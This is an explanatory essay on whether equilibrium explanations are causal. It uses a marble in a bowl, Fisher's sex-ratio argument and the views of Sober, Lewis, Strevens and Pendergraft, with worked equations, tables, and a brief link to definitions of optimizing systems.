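# Are optimization explanations causal? The marble in the bowl, attractors and difference-makers

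## What does it mean to explain why a marble rests at the bottom of a bowl?

An equilibrium explanation accounts for a system's state by showing that the system would have reached it from any of many starting states. For example, a marble released inside the rim of a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. We can explain why it rests there without knowing where it started. Physicists often explain gases this way, biologists the traits of organisms, and social scientists the outcomes of games. Philosophers of science disagree about whether these explanations are causal, and the debate usually starts from Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983).

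One way to explain why the marble is at the bottom of the bowl is to describe its path: a child let go of it 10 cm to the right of the centre, gravity pulled it down the slope, friction slowed it, and it came to rest at the lowest point. Another way, the equilibrium explanation, is to say that it would have ended up there from any starting point inside the rim, because the wall slopes down towards the bottom from every side and the marble loses energy as it moves. Both have the same explanandum (the fact to be explained), which is that the marble is at the bottom.

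The same choice comes up with a cup of coffee that has gone cold. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik asks why the coffee on her desk is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. She could answer that eight ounces of coffee at 170 degrees went into a 70-degree room four hours ago, and then calculate the rate of heat loss from evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. Or she could answer that the coffee has been sitting in a 70-degree room for hours. Potochnik thinks the short answer is at least sometimes the better explanation. This is a difficulty for the view that explaining something means listing its causes, since the long answer includes far more of them.

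### Equilibria, attractors and basins

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. Rutgers University's *Equilibrium*, a classroom physics demonstration, uses a ball and a curved mirror to show that equilibria differ in what happens after a small disturbance. When the mirror is turned up like a bowl, a ball pushed aside returns to the middle, so the equilibrium there is stable. When the mirror is turned over like a hill, a ball can balance on the top, but the equilibrium is unstable because a slight nudge sends the ball away for good. A ball nudged on a flat table neither returns nor moves further away, and physicists call its equilibrium neutral.

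An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many different starting states. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system moves to it. For the marble, the attractor is rest at the bottom, and the basin is roughly the inside of the bowl. This is only approximate because a starting state includes the marble's speed as well as its position, and a marble flung hard enough from inside the bowl will clear the rim.

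Sober classifies equilibria by the size of their basins, as the philosopher Garrett Pendergraft explains in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*. An equilibrium is global if the system reaches it from (almost) every starting state, and local if the system reaches it only from some range of them. The more local an equilibrium is, the more an explainer has to specify about how the system started. Whether the marble's equilibrium is global or local depends on which starting states we consider. The bottom of the bowl is a global equilibrium if we consider only gentle releases inside the rim, but a local one if we also include releases over the kitchen floor.

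### A model of the bowl

The marble's behaviour is easy to work out exactly if friction is heavy. Fill the bowl with thick syrup, and take a slice through the middle, so that one number x gives the marble's horizontal position in centimetres. Let b be the position of the bottom. The wall gets steeper further out, so gravity drives the marble back towards the bottom with a force roughly proportional to its distance from it, x − b. The syrup resists with a force proportional to the marble's speed. If the syrup is thick enough, the marble has next to no momentum, and the two forces balance at every moment. Its speed is then proportional to the distance it still has to go:

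dx/dt = −k(x − b)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the position changes, and the minus sign means that the marble always moves towards b. The positive number k combines the marble's weight, the curvature of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup, and it determines how quickly the marble approaches b.

To solve the equation, write u for the displacement x − b. Then du/dt = −ku, so u shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. Only an exponential does that: u(t) = u₀e^(−kt), where u₀ is the displacement at the start. Putting x back in, with x₀ for the starting position, gives

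x(t) = b + (x₀ − b)e^(−kt)

The starting position appears only once on the right-hand side, in a term whose multiplier shrinks towards zero over time, so the right-hand side approaches b. With b = 0 and k = 1 per second, the marble moves as follows from three different starting positions.

| Start (cm) | After 1 s (cm) | After 3 s (cm) | After 7 s (cm) | Time to come within 0.01 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
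| 10 | 3.68 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 6.9 s |
| −6 | −2.21 | −0.30 | −0.005 | 6.4 s |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 5.7 s |

After 7 seconds all three marbles lie within 0.01 cm of the bottom. The outermost two began 16 cm apart and are now about 0.015 cm apart. If a rough measurement shows only that a marble is within 0.01 cm of the bottom at 7 seconds, we can infer only that it started within about 11 cm of the bottom, which is true of any starting point in a bowl of ordinary size.

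The model is idealized in two ways that matter later. First, an exponential never quite reaches zero, so "the marble is at the bottom" has to mean that it is within some tolerance of the bottom, here 0.01 cm. (A real marble in a dry bowl stops completely, but friction and tiny bumps in the surface may halt it slightly off centre, at a point that can depend on where it came from.) Second, the equation contains no rim. Under the equation alone, the marble approaches b from any distance, so we have to add the edge of the basin from knowledge of the actual bowl.

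Turning the bowl over changes the sign, giving dx/dt = +k(x − b). A marble exactly at b still stays there, so b is still an equilibrium. But a displacement of 0.01 cm now grows to 10 cm in 6.9 seconds, the reverse of the table's top row.

### Why friction belongs in the explanation

It is tempting to think that the shape of the bowl does all the work. It doesn't. Take away the syrup and every other source of friction, and gravity still pushes the marble towards the bottom, but nothing stops it when it gets there. The force now sets the marble's acceleration instead of its speed, and a marble let go from rest moves as

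x(t) = b + (x₀ − b)cos(ωt)

where ω, like k, is a positive number that fixes the pace. With b = 0 and ω = 1 per second, a marble from 10 cm reaches the bottom after about 1.6 seconds, passes through it at 10 cm per second, climbs to 10 cm on the far side, and is back where it began after 6.3 seconds. It does this forever. At the 7-second mark, when the marbles in syrup were all at the bottom, the frictionless ones from 10, −6 and 3 cm are at about 7.5, −4.5 and 2.3 cm.

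In the frictionless bowl, the bottom is still an equilibrium, and a force still pulls a displaced marble back towards it. But the bottom is not an attractor, because no marble that starts elsewhere ever settles there. The marble keeps climbing as far from the bottom as it started, first on one side and then on the other, so the effect of its starting position never fades. In the ordinary bowl, that effect fades because of dissipation, the loss of the marble's energy of motion as heat. "It would have ended up there from anywhere inside the rim" is therefore a claim about both slope and friction. Even a little friction is enough. In a nearly frictionless bowl, the marble swings in ever smaller arcs and settles in the same place as a marble in syrup, though by a very different path.

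### Causes and difference-makers

Whether an equilibrium explanation is causal depends a good deal on what a causal explanation is. Most of this literature works from David Lewis's proposal, in *Causal Explanation*, that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." An event's causal history consists of its causes, their causes, and so on back. In Lewis's example, a car crash was caused by the icy road, the bald tire, the drunk driver and the blind corner, and also by whatever caused each of those, down to the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis also counts standing conditions as events, such as the presence of copper in a sample, so a marble's lying at rest at the bottom of a bowl can have a causal history.

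The important word in Lewis's definition is "information", and he insists that naming a cause is only one way to give it. An explainer can also describe the general form of the process that led to the event. One form he mentions is underdamped negative feedback, which is a fair description of a marble swinging to rest in a bowl with little friction.

Lewis's histories are enormous, and most of what they contain is of no use to someone who wants to know why the marble is where it is. Philosophers therefore look for difference-makers, which are factors whose absence or change in value would have changed the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known ways to find them. Michael Strevens starts from a complete physical account of what led to the event and removes or weakens every detail that the event did not need.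 To explain only that a window shattered, for example, he would remove whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. James Woodward asks whether the outcome would change under an intervention, in which someone changes one factor from outside in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. For example, birth-control pills make no difference to whether a man becomes pregnant, since he would not become pregnant without them either.

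### Where, when and by which path

Which factors make a difference depends on the outcome being explained. "Why is the marble at the bottom?" can combine at least three questions: where the marble rests, when it arrives, and which path it takes.

The marble's starting position makes no difference to where it comes to rest, as long as it starts inside the basin and enough time passes. The position of the bottom does make a difference, since moving the bowl a foot to the left moves the resting place a foot to the left.

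For when it arrives, the starting position matters. Setting the remaining distance in the solution equal to a tolerance ε and solving for time gives

t = (1/k) ln(|x₀ − b| / ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From 10 cm with a tolerance of 0.01 cm this is ln 1000, about 6.9 seconds, and from 3 cm it is ln 300, about 5.7 seconds. The dependence is weak (more than three times the distance adds only 1.2 seconds), but it is there, and an explanation of the arrival time that left out the starting distance would be a bad one. Only the distance counts here, however, and not the side. A marble from −10 cm arrives at the same moment as a marble from 10 cm.

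The side the marble starts on also affects its path. Marbles that start at 10 and −10 cm follow paths with no point in common until the bottom. An explanation of why the marble came down the right-hand wall has to mention that it started on the right.

Lewis makes such differences explicit by asking why one thing happened rather than another. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also part of the causal history of the trip, but it would have been the wrong answer, because it would equally have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. The right answer leaves out whatever the actual history shares with the alternatives. The same applies to the marble. It took 6.9 seconds rather than 5.7 because it started at 10 cm rather than 3 cm. But starting at 10 cm doesn't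 explain why it is at the bottom rather than halfway up the wall, since a marble stuck halfway up on a piece of chewing gum might have started at 10 cm too.

Both sides of the disagreement about equilibrium explanations are mostly talking about where the marble rests, and both can accept every equation above. Much of their disagreement would be merely verbal if one side were talking instead about how the marble got there.

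Sober holds that an equilibrium explanation is not causal, because it shows that the system would have reached the same outcome by any of many causal paths, and does not identify the one it took. On this view, the attractor account, the explanation works by describing the system's structure. According to Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, Sober's main example was the roughly equal numbers of men and women in the human population, not a marble. On the opposing view, the difference-maker account, the explanation is causal because it identifies the factors on which the outcome depends, whether or not it traces a path. Potochnik names Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski among the philosophers who count equilibrium explanations as causal.

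The second camp may well be the larger one. Bradford Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, remarks that philosophers now widely reject Sober's conclusion. But Skow is a party to the dispute, since he defends the view that explanations of events are causal. Potochnik also lists Collin Rice as a more recent author who thinks equilibrium explanations are at least not straightforwardly causal.

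The answer matters outside the philosophy of explanation because people also use convergence to define optimization. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of states to a small target set despite perturbations. A marble in a bowl seems to fit, since it comes to rest in the same place from many starting points and returns there after a nudge. Coffee cooling to room temperature seems to fit too. If an explanation of where a system settles needs only the attractor and its basin, it is hard to see how that explanation could distinguish the marble from a thermostat or a chess program. If it must also include difference-makers, we can compare what would have to change in each system to make it settle somewhere else.

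## Why did Elliott Sober argue that equilibrium explanations are not causal?

Sober's main example is the roughly equal numbers of men and women, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher explained in 1930. When one sex is scarcer, parents who have more children of that sex end up with more grandchildren, so natural selection pushes the ratio back towards 1:1. Sober accepted this explanation but denied that it identifies the cause of the ratio. His argument is much easier to judge once we have worked through Fisher's.

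### Fisher's sex-ratio argument

The reasoning covers parents, their children and their grandchildren. Suppose the children are 40 males and 60 females, who together have 120 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 120/40 = 3 offspring and the females average 120/60 = 2. The males average more because there are fewer of them, not because they are more fertile.

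If couples in the previous generation each have four children, a couple with four sons can expect 12 grandchildren, a couple with two sons and two daughters can expect 10, and a couple with four daughters can expect 8. If couples differ in how likely they are to have sons, and their children inherit that tendency, the tendency to have sons will spread and the share of males will rise.

*What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, a chapter of Sober's textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, gives the general formula. If m males and f females together have N offspring, a son gives his mother N/m grandchildren on average and a daughter gives her N/f, so offspring of the scarcer sex always give her more. Here is how the advantage changes with the sex ratio in a population of 100 that has 120 offspring.

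| Males : females | Offspring per male | Offspring per female | Grandchildren from four sons | Grandchildren from four daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 : 80 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 : 60 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 49 : 51 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 50 : 50 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 60 : 40 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

*Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* lists as a separate step that the advantage of having sons shrinks as the ratio approaches 1:1. Beyond 1:1, having sons becomes a disadvantage. At exactly 1:1, every family of four brings 9.6 grandchildren whatever its mix of sons and daughters, so selection favours no mix over another. The 1:1 ratio is therefore an attractor, and its basin contains every ratio except all male and all female. Individual families don't have to be balanced, since a population in which half the couples have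 only sons and the other half only daughters is also at equilibrium.

The average also doesn't depend on which males father the offspring. If 10 of the 40 males father 12 offspring each and the other 30 father none, the average is still 3. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober credits this step to Carl Düsing, who published the N/m and N/f argument in 1884. Darwin's earlier explanation depended on monogamy, so it had trouble with polygamous species that have even sex ratios, while Düsing's averages hold for both monogamous and polygamous species.

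Fisher's own conclusion was slightly different. He argued that parents would come to spend equally on sons and daughters, which gives equal numbers only if the two cost the same to raise. Write c_m for the cost of an average son and c_f for the cost of an average daughter. A unit of effort spent on sons then brings N/(m·c_m) grandchildren, and a unit spent on daughters brings N/(f·c_f). Neither is the better investment when m·c_m = f·c_f, or

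m/f = c_f/c_m

This helps explain a small departure from 1:1 that people noticed long before Fisher. In the early 18th century, the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed that each birth in London had an 18/35 probability of being a boy, or 18 boys for every 17 girls. More boys than girls die before birth and in childhood, so parents devote fewer resources to the average son. If the average daughter takes about 6% more resources than the average son, Fisher's equilibrium at birth is 18 to 17. For the rest of the argument, we can assume that sons and daughters take equal resources and that the equilibrium is 1:1.

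Fisher's argument also assumes that the offspring mate at random across the population. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that selection can favour a large surplus of females when they don't. His example was a wasp that lays her eggs inside another insect, where her sons and daughters mate with each other before the daughters leave. Suppose she lays ten eggs and each of her daughters will do the same. Five sons and five daughters give her 50 grandoffspring, while one son and nine daughters give her 90, provided that one son can fertilize all his sisters. So where the attractor lies depends on who mates with whom, much as the marble's resting place depends on where the bowl is.

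### From Fisher to the conclusion

Sober's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A causal explanation of an event shows what actually produced it.
2. An equilibrium explanation shows that the event would have happened under any of many causal scenarios, without showing which of them took place.
3. A set of possible causal scenarios joined by "or" may fail to identify the cause.
4. So an equilibrium explanation is not a causal explanation.

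On the first premise, Skow quotes a passage in which Sober says that a causal explanation of the sex ratio would presumably describe "some earlier state of the population" and the forces that moved it from there to its present state. For example, using invented figures, part of the explanation might be that 47% of people were male in the year 1000, selection favoured parents who had more sons, and by 1100 the figure was 48%. With enough records, we could continue the series to the present day.

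Fisher's explanation contains no such series. Skow describes it as a set of conditional facts, one for each year in the sufficiently distant past. If the ratio in any one of those years had been anything other than all male or all female, the ratio today would still be 1:1. We don't learn from this whether selection favoured sons for most of human history because males were scarce, daughters because females were, or first one and then the other. The second premise therefore seems right about Fisher's explanation.

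The third premise is about disjunctions, which are statements of the form "A or B". Pendergraft quotes Sober as saying that disjunctions of causal scenarios "will sometimes fail to say what the cause is". A doctor who works out that a patient's fever comes from either flu or malaria has learned something, but has not yet found the cause. Likewise, "males were scarce and selection favoured sons, or females were scarce and selection favoured daughters" leaves open which of the two happened.

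Some disjunctions are harmless. If a bull charges at anything scarlet or crimson or any other shade of red, we can drop the list and say that it charges at red things. Sober objects to disjunctions that we can't eliminate this way, writing that "causality abhors an ineliminable disjunction". His conclusion therefore requires the list of possible starting ratios to be more like flu and malaria than like shades of red. That is open to dispute, because "the population was never all male or all female" looks like a single fact about the past, and Skow thinks that this fact is the cause.

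### From global to local equilibria

Sober also has a more general model, with a diagram that Pendergraft reproduces. Every organism in a population has one of two traits, A or B. The diagram plots the fitness of each trait (the expected number of offspring of an organism with that trait) against how common the trait is. Each trait is fitter when it is in the minority. The two lines cross at a point E, where the traits are equally fit and their proportions stop changing.

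We can put illustrative numbers on the lines. Let p be the share of the population with trait A, and suppose the fitnesses are

W_A = 3 − 2p and W_B = 1 + 3p

They are equal at p = 0.4, so E is a population that is 40% A. If offspring always have their parent's trait, the share of A in the next generation is A's offspring divided by everyone's:

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

If a population starts at 10% A, W_A is 2.8 and W_B is 1.3, so the share of A rises to 0.28/1.45, or about 19%, after one generation. It is 28% after two generations, 39% after five and 40% after ten. In a population that starts at 90% A, the share falls to 74% after one generation, 58% after two, 42% after five and 40% after ten. By then, the two populations are the same to the nearest tenth of a percent, so we can't tell from their present composition which one started at 10%. The equilibrium is stable, since selection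 reverses any small departure from it.

Two kinds of population never reach E. If there are no A organisms, none can reproduce, so A's share stays at 0%. If every organism is A, the share stays at 100%. Sober calls these absorbing states, because the forces in the model can't move a population out of them. (Mutation could, by producing an organism with the missing trait, but he leaves it out of the model.) An explanation of why the population is at E therefore has to include the fact that both traits were present at the start. It needs no other information about the starting point, so Sober counts the equilibrium as global.

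If we swap the lines, each trait does better when it is common. E is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. A population that starts at 41% A moves towards 100% A, and one that starts at 39% moves towards 0%. To explain why a population is almost entirely A, we still don't need to give its exact starting share, but we now have to say that it was above 40%, because all-A is only a local equilibrium.

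Global and local are therefore the ends of a continuum. To explain where a marble in a single bowl came to rest, we only have to say that it started somewhere inside the rim. For a marble in an egg tray, we have to say which hollow it started over, and the more hollows the tray has for its size, the more precise we have to be. On a flat table, a marble that we set down gently stays where we put it, so to explain where it is now, we have to say exactly where it started.

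Sober's conclusion therefore applies more strongly to some equilibrium explanations than to others. At the global end, we can explain the outcome while knowing almost nothing about how the system began. At the local end, the explanation has to include the actual starting state, and if it also includes the forces that acted, it satisfies his first premise like any ordinary causal explanation. Pendergraft makes the same point about an equilibrium explanation that includes full information about both. In Sober's argument, an equilibrium explanation is non-causal because it leaves out the actual history, not because it mentions an equilibrium.

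### Where the marble comes from

The marble in the bowl does not seem to be Sober's example. In the passages that Skow and Pendergraft quote to set out his argument, he discusses sex ratios and fitness functions and mentions no ball, marble or bowl. The scientific works in his bibliography are all on evolution and population genetics. He may mention a ball elsewhere in the paper, but his argument does not rest on one.

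In *Depth* (2008, p. 268), Michael Strevens considers a ball released on the lip of a basin, which comes to rest at the lowest point no matter where on the lip it started. Pendergraft quotes the passage. Strevens argues against Sober's conclusion. He thinks such an explanation does describe the actual causal process, but very abstractly.

The choice of example may affect how plausible Sober's view seems. Gravity and friction are uncontroversial causes, and we can watch them act on a marble, so it sounds odd to call an explanation that relies on them non-causal. Fisher's explanation relies on differences in the average number of grandchildren, and Pendergraft notes that it is contentious even to call natural selection a force. Someone who finds Sober convincing about sex ratios but not about marbles may be responding to this difference rather than to anything about equilibria. Sober's three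 premises apply equally to both cases. For example, saying that the marble would have reached the bottom from anywhere inside the rim doesn't specify which side of the bowl it rolled down.

### The premise that carries the argument

Sober accepts that sex ratios have causes. In describing the continuum, he writes of what "in fact caused" the system's state, namely where it started and which forces acted on it. He claims that we can explain the state while knowing little about these causes. When the equilibrium is global, he says, we are "in one natural sense, ignorant of the event's cause", and yet we can explain the event. The phrase "in one natural sense" leaves room for another sense in which we do know something about the cause.

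An equilibrium explanation still needs some history, as Sober's later account of Fisher shows. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* treats Fisher's model as an if/then statement. It would be true of life in a distant galaxy if that life met the assumptions, and it would still be true if no population anywhere met them. So the model alone can't explain why the human sex ratio is close to 1:1. We have to add facts about what actually happened: that human parents differed in their tendency to have sons or daughters, that their children inherited the difference, that people did not mate mainly with their siblings, and that neither sex was ever missing. Fisher's explanation leaves out most of the population's history but depends on some of it, and the second premise is defensible only if it allows for this.

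Almost anyone can accept that equilibrium explanations fit many possible histories, and that a list of possible histories may not reveal the actual one. This counts against their being causal only if Sober's first premise is right and a causal explanation has to identify the actual history. A doctor who narrows a fever down to flu or malaria has given the patient some information about its cause, though not a diagnosis. On Lewis's broader view, an explanation only has to provide information about an event's causal history.

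Pendergraft calls the stricter demand the Causal Process Requirement: an explanation must identify at least part of the process that actually produced the event. He develops it from the work of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that we explain events by tracing the processes and interactions that led to them. Pendergraft believes that explanations of events must be causal in some sense, but he accepts that equilibrium explanations are counterexamples to the Causal Process Requirement. Sober's bibliography lists a book and two papers by Salmon, but only "Causation" (1973) by Lewis. Lewis published "Causal Explanation" in 1986, three years after Sober's paper.

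The first premise has some merit. When people ask what caused an accident, they usually want to know what happened. An investigator who shows only that any of five faults would have brought down a plane has not finished the investigation. But we want to know which fault it was partly because that is the one we have to fix. Knowing whether the human population was 47% or 53% male in the year 1000 has no similar use. The population would have ended up at the same ratio either way, so the answer would not help someone who wanted to change that ratio.

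In a 2007 paper, Sober describes the theory of sex ratios in causal terms, calling mating patterns "positive causal factors" for sex ratios. Random mating raises the probability that parents will spend equally on sons and daughters, and inbreeding raises the probability of a surplus of females. "Breeding pattern is to sex ratio as smoking is to cancer", he writes, and he thinks that biologists can test both claims in the same way, by comparing cases that are otherwise similar. This doesn't contradict his 1983 paper, which is about explaining the state of one particular population. Smoking causes cancer, but that doesn't establish what caused a particular smoker's cancer. Sober does, however, accept a causal claim about breeding pattern, which determines where Fisher's equilibrium lies. He can still deny that Fisher's explanation is causal, but only by insisting that a causal explanation of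 the human sex ratio must describe how this population reached that ratio.

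## Can an explanation be causal if it leaves out the actual path?

Sober's critics can accept that an equilibrium explanation leaves out the path a system took, because they deny that a causal explanation has to include it. On their view, explaining the marble's position by the slope of the bowl, gravity and friction describes, in very general terms, the process that brought this marble to the bottom. This raises the question of how general such a description can get before it no longer describes anything.

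### How little can an explainer know?

Salmon set a strict standard for causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he worked almost entirely with physical examples such as colliding billiard balls, and we can follow a billiard ball up to a collision and away from it. If every causal explanation has to follow processes like this, an explainer must identify at least some part of the marble's path. This standard is hard to meet even in physics. Woodward objected, in a passage that Pendergraft quotes, that tracing each process is often hopeless when very many of them interact. To explain how a gas behaves, physicists describe what it does as a whole or on average.

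Lewis asks for much less. He remarks in a footnote that Salmon connects explanation with causation in much the same way as he does, but Lewis accepts several kinds of statement that identify no particular cause. An explainer can say that an event's history includes something of a certain kind, without knowing which thing it was. Lewis's example "We have lungs because they keep us alive" tells us that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, and a speaker can say this without knowing what that process is. An explainer can also say what the history does not include. If we are told that a CIA man was in the room by coincidence when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, we learn that no recent plot brought the CIA man there.

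Lewis thinks there is some explanatory information even in the stock example of an empty explanation, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The doctor's statement implies that something about the opium itself is responsible. This rules out, for example, the possibility that opium is inert and that merchants who want to sell it as a sleeping drug secretly give a real sleeping drug to every patient who takes it. For Lewis, information is explanatory if it rules out at least some hypotheses about an event's history.

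Sober thought that a standard like this would make almost any fact causal information. In Skow's version of his example, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 15-metre shadow at 9 a.m. This seems to reveal that whatever caused the flagpole's height produced a pole that could cast such a shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Skow replies that the shadow's length doesn't narrow down the possible causes of the height. He seems to be right, since anything that produces a 10-metre flagpole produces one that casts that shadow. A statement gives causal information only if it excludes some of the histories that end in the outcome we want to explain.

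The equilibrium explanation of the marble does exclude some histories. A marble at the bottom of a bowl may have rolled there, but someone may also have lowered it in with tweezers or dragged it there with a magnet under the bowl. Explaining its position by slope, gravity and friction excludes the tweezers and the magnet, but leaves open which side it rolled down. Fisher's explanation likewise excludes histories in which parents never differed in their tendency to have sons and the sex ratio happened to be even from the start.

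Equilibrium explanations are causal by Lewis's standard, but this is a weak reply to Sober because explanations that cite a dormitive virtue meet the same standard. A better reply would show that an equilibrium explanation contains the right information about causes, not just some information about them.

### Strevens's procedure

In *Depth*, a short article about his book of the same title, Strevens (2011) argues that a causal explanation should include only the factors that make a difference to whether an event occurs, and omit those that affect only how it occurs. He calls this the kairetic account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. We find the difference-makers by starting with a detailed causal model and making it as abstract as we can.

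The detailed model is a set of true statements from which the event can be derived, and the derivation has to mirror the causal process that produced the event. Strevens calls such a derivation a causal entailment. Calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't qualify, because the calculation runs from effect to cause. We then remove or weaken each statement, as long as the event still follows from what remains.

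Removing a statement from an explanation leaves open whether it is true, whereas denying it assumes it is false. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, illustrates this with a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. If we remove the statement about gravity, we leave open how strong gravity is rather than assuming there is none. Gravity could then be strong enough to bring the ball down long before it reaches the jar. It no longer follows that the jar breaks, so gravity made a difference.

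Strevens also insists that the event being explained be fairly coarse, such as the jar's breaking rather than the exact flight of every shard, because otherwise almost every physical influence would make a difference. For example, the marble in syrup is 0.009 cm from the bottom after 7 seconds if it starts at 10 cm, and 0.003 cm away if it starts at 3 cm. We can leave out where it started when explaining why it is within 0.01 cm of the bottom, but not when explaining why it is exactly 0.009 cm away.

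Take a marble that someone released from 10 cm in a bowl whose rim is 12 cm from the centre, with k = 1 per second, and suppose we want to explain why it is within 0.01 cm of the bottom one minute later. We can weaken the statement about its starting point to "somewhere inside the rim". We can also weaken the statement about k. A marble from the rim is within the tolerance after 60 seconds if

12e^(−60k) ≤ 0.01

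which holds whenever k is at least (ln 1200)/60, or about 0.12 per second. The syrup could therefore be eight times as thick. The bowl could also be on the Moon, where the marble would weigh a sixth as much and k would be about 0.17. Even the equation is more specific than it needs to be. The marble's speed doesn't have to be proportional to its remaining distance, as long as it never falls below 0.12 times that distance per second.

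Some statements can be weakened but not removed:

| Full model | After weakening | What could happen if we removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone released the marble at rest, 10 cm to the right | Someone released it gently inside the rim | It could have started over the floor |
| The wall has this exact curve | The wall slopes down to the bottom from every side | It could be sitting on a flat tray |
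| The marble has this exact weight | Gravity pulls it down hard enough to move it in time | It could be floating where it started |
| The syrup has this exact thickness | There is enough friction to stop the marble, but not so much that it takes over a minute | It could still be swinging |
| Nothing else moved the marble | Nothing else moved the marble | A child could have taken it out |
| The marble was at 3.68 cm after 1 second and 0.50 cm after 3 seconds | (Nothing) | It would still be at the bottom |

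Friction has to stay, as the frictionless bowl showed, but its exact strength does not. The path drops out entirely.

Sober takes the missing path as evidence that the explanation isn't causal. Strevens thinks a causal explanation should omit the path, because the path makes no difference to where the system ends up. Answering Sober's 1983 argument requires only the weaker claim that a causal explanation can omit the path, even if omitting it doesn't make the explanation better. Pendergraft quotes a later paper in which Sober says that more abstract explanations are not better "in any absolute sense".

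### Flu or malaria, or shades of red?

Weakening a statement can make it a worse explanation. Given suitable background facts, "a rock hit the window" and "a rock hit the window or a sonic boom did" both entail that the window broke. The second statement is weaker, so the procedure seems to select it, but it is a worse explanation for roughly the same reason that "flu or malaria" is a poor diagnosis.

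Strevens therefore requires an explanatory model to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways it could be true must form one connected group of similar causal processes. A review of his book *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives a test for this. For each way the model could be true, we trace the path the system would take through its possible states. The model passes if all these paths together form an unbroken bundle. Passing is necessary for cohesion but not sufficient.

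The marble passes the test easily. In the syrup, two marbles that start a millimetre apart are never more than a millimetre apart on the way down. We can move the starting point in tiny steps from 10 cm on the right, through the bottom, to 10 cm on the left, and the path changes only slightly at each step. The whole basin of any stable resting state is connected in this way, if the system changes continuously under fixed laws. Every path that starts in the basin stays in it and leads to the neighbourhood of the same resting state, so we can connect any two starting states by following one path down and the other back up.

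Fisher's case is similar, because selection for sons changes gradually into selection for daughters as the sex ratio shifts. In the earlier population of 100 with 120 offspring, a son brings 1.00 more grandchildren than a daughter when there are 40 males and 60 females, 0.10 more at 49 to 51, the same number at 50 to 50, and 0.10 fewer at 51 to 49. Sober's disjunction, "Males were scarce and selection favoured sons, or females were scarce and selection favoured daughters", therefore describes two ends of one range rather than two different causes, and we can replace it with "neither sex was ever missing". Sober is right that some disjunctions fail to identify a cause, but the starting points in a single basin look more like shades of red than like flu and malaria.

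This answer depends on the notion of cohesion, which has critics. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complain that Strevens offers "hints of measures, but no measures" of how general or cohesive a model is, although his procedure has to trade one off against the other. Ned Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, stresses that we have to compare entire processes, not just their beginnings. Two projectiles may leave the launcher at almost the same speed, but one breaks a window by hitting it and the other by breaking the sound barrier. A test that follows whole paths partly meets this demand.

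Hall's larger doubt is about what makes two processes similar. Strevens hopes that fundamental physics will settle this, which Hall considers hopelessly optimistic. It is hard to see how particle physics could show that a population with 41% males resembles one with 42%. Strevens can treat births and deaths as background, which he calls putting them in a framework, and apply his test only to the rest. Hall suggests instead counting processes as similar when grouping them gives us informative, unified generalizations. Fisher's range does well by this standard, because the two formulas N/m and N/f cover every ratio in it.

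The test of unbroken paths is also too weak to separate different forces. Suppose we gradually turn down gravity while turning up a magnet under the bowl, adjusting the magnet so that the marble's motion is the same in every mixture, from all gravity to all magnet. "Gravity or a magnet brought it down" then passes the test, although it seems as bad as "a rock or a sonic boom". To exclude it, Strevens needs to say that gravity and magnetism are different kinds of cause, however similar the motion. Not knowing which force acted seems a more serious gap than not knowing where the marble started.

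### Two kinds of ignorance

Pendergraft's reply to Sober starts from this difference. Sober's continuum from global to local equilibria combines ignorance of the initial conditions with ignorance of the forces. Pendergraft puts these on separate scales, because how local an equilibrium is doesn't determine how much we need to know about the forces.

Sober's population with two traits, A and B, illustrates this. Suppose we know only that both traits were present at the start, which is the least we can know about the initial conditions. If we also know the exact fitness functions, W_A = 3 − 2p and W_B = 1 + 3p, where p is the frequency of A, we can deduce that the population will settle at 40% A. If we know only that each trait does better when it is rare, we can explain why neither trait disappears, but not why the figure is 40% rather than 70%. If we know nothing about selection, we can say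 only that the population somehow ends up at 40%.

Pendergraft measures information by how many possible histories it rules out, but only within a single system. He uses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright to show why a general measure would not work. A house burns down after a candle falls on a curtain. "The candle fell on the curtain" rules out more histories than "the curtain caught fire", since it excludes an electrical fault. But suppose the candle had fallen on the curtain before, so the owners had treated the curtain with fire retardant. We may then learn more from hearing that a recent cleaning wore the retardant off.

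Pendergraft is most interested in explanations that give little information about forces. He argues that an equilibrium explanation with no such information explains next to nothing. Suppose a cloth hides a bowl, and in a thousand trials a marble released anywhere under the cloth ends up at the same spot. We can predict where the next marble will go, but we would still want to know why. As far as we can tell, the cause could be a bowl, a magnet or someone quickly moving the marble by hand.

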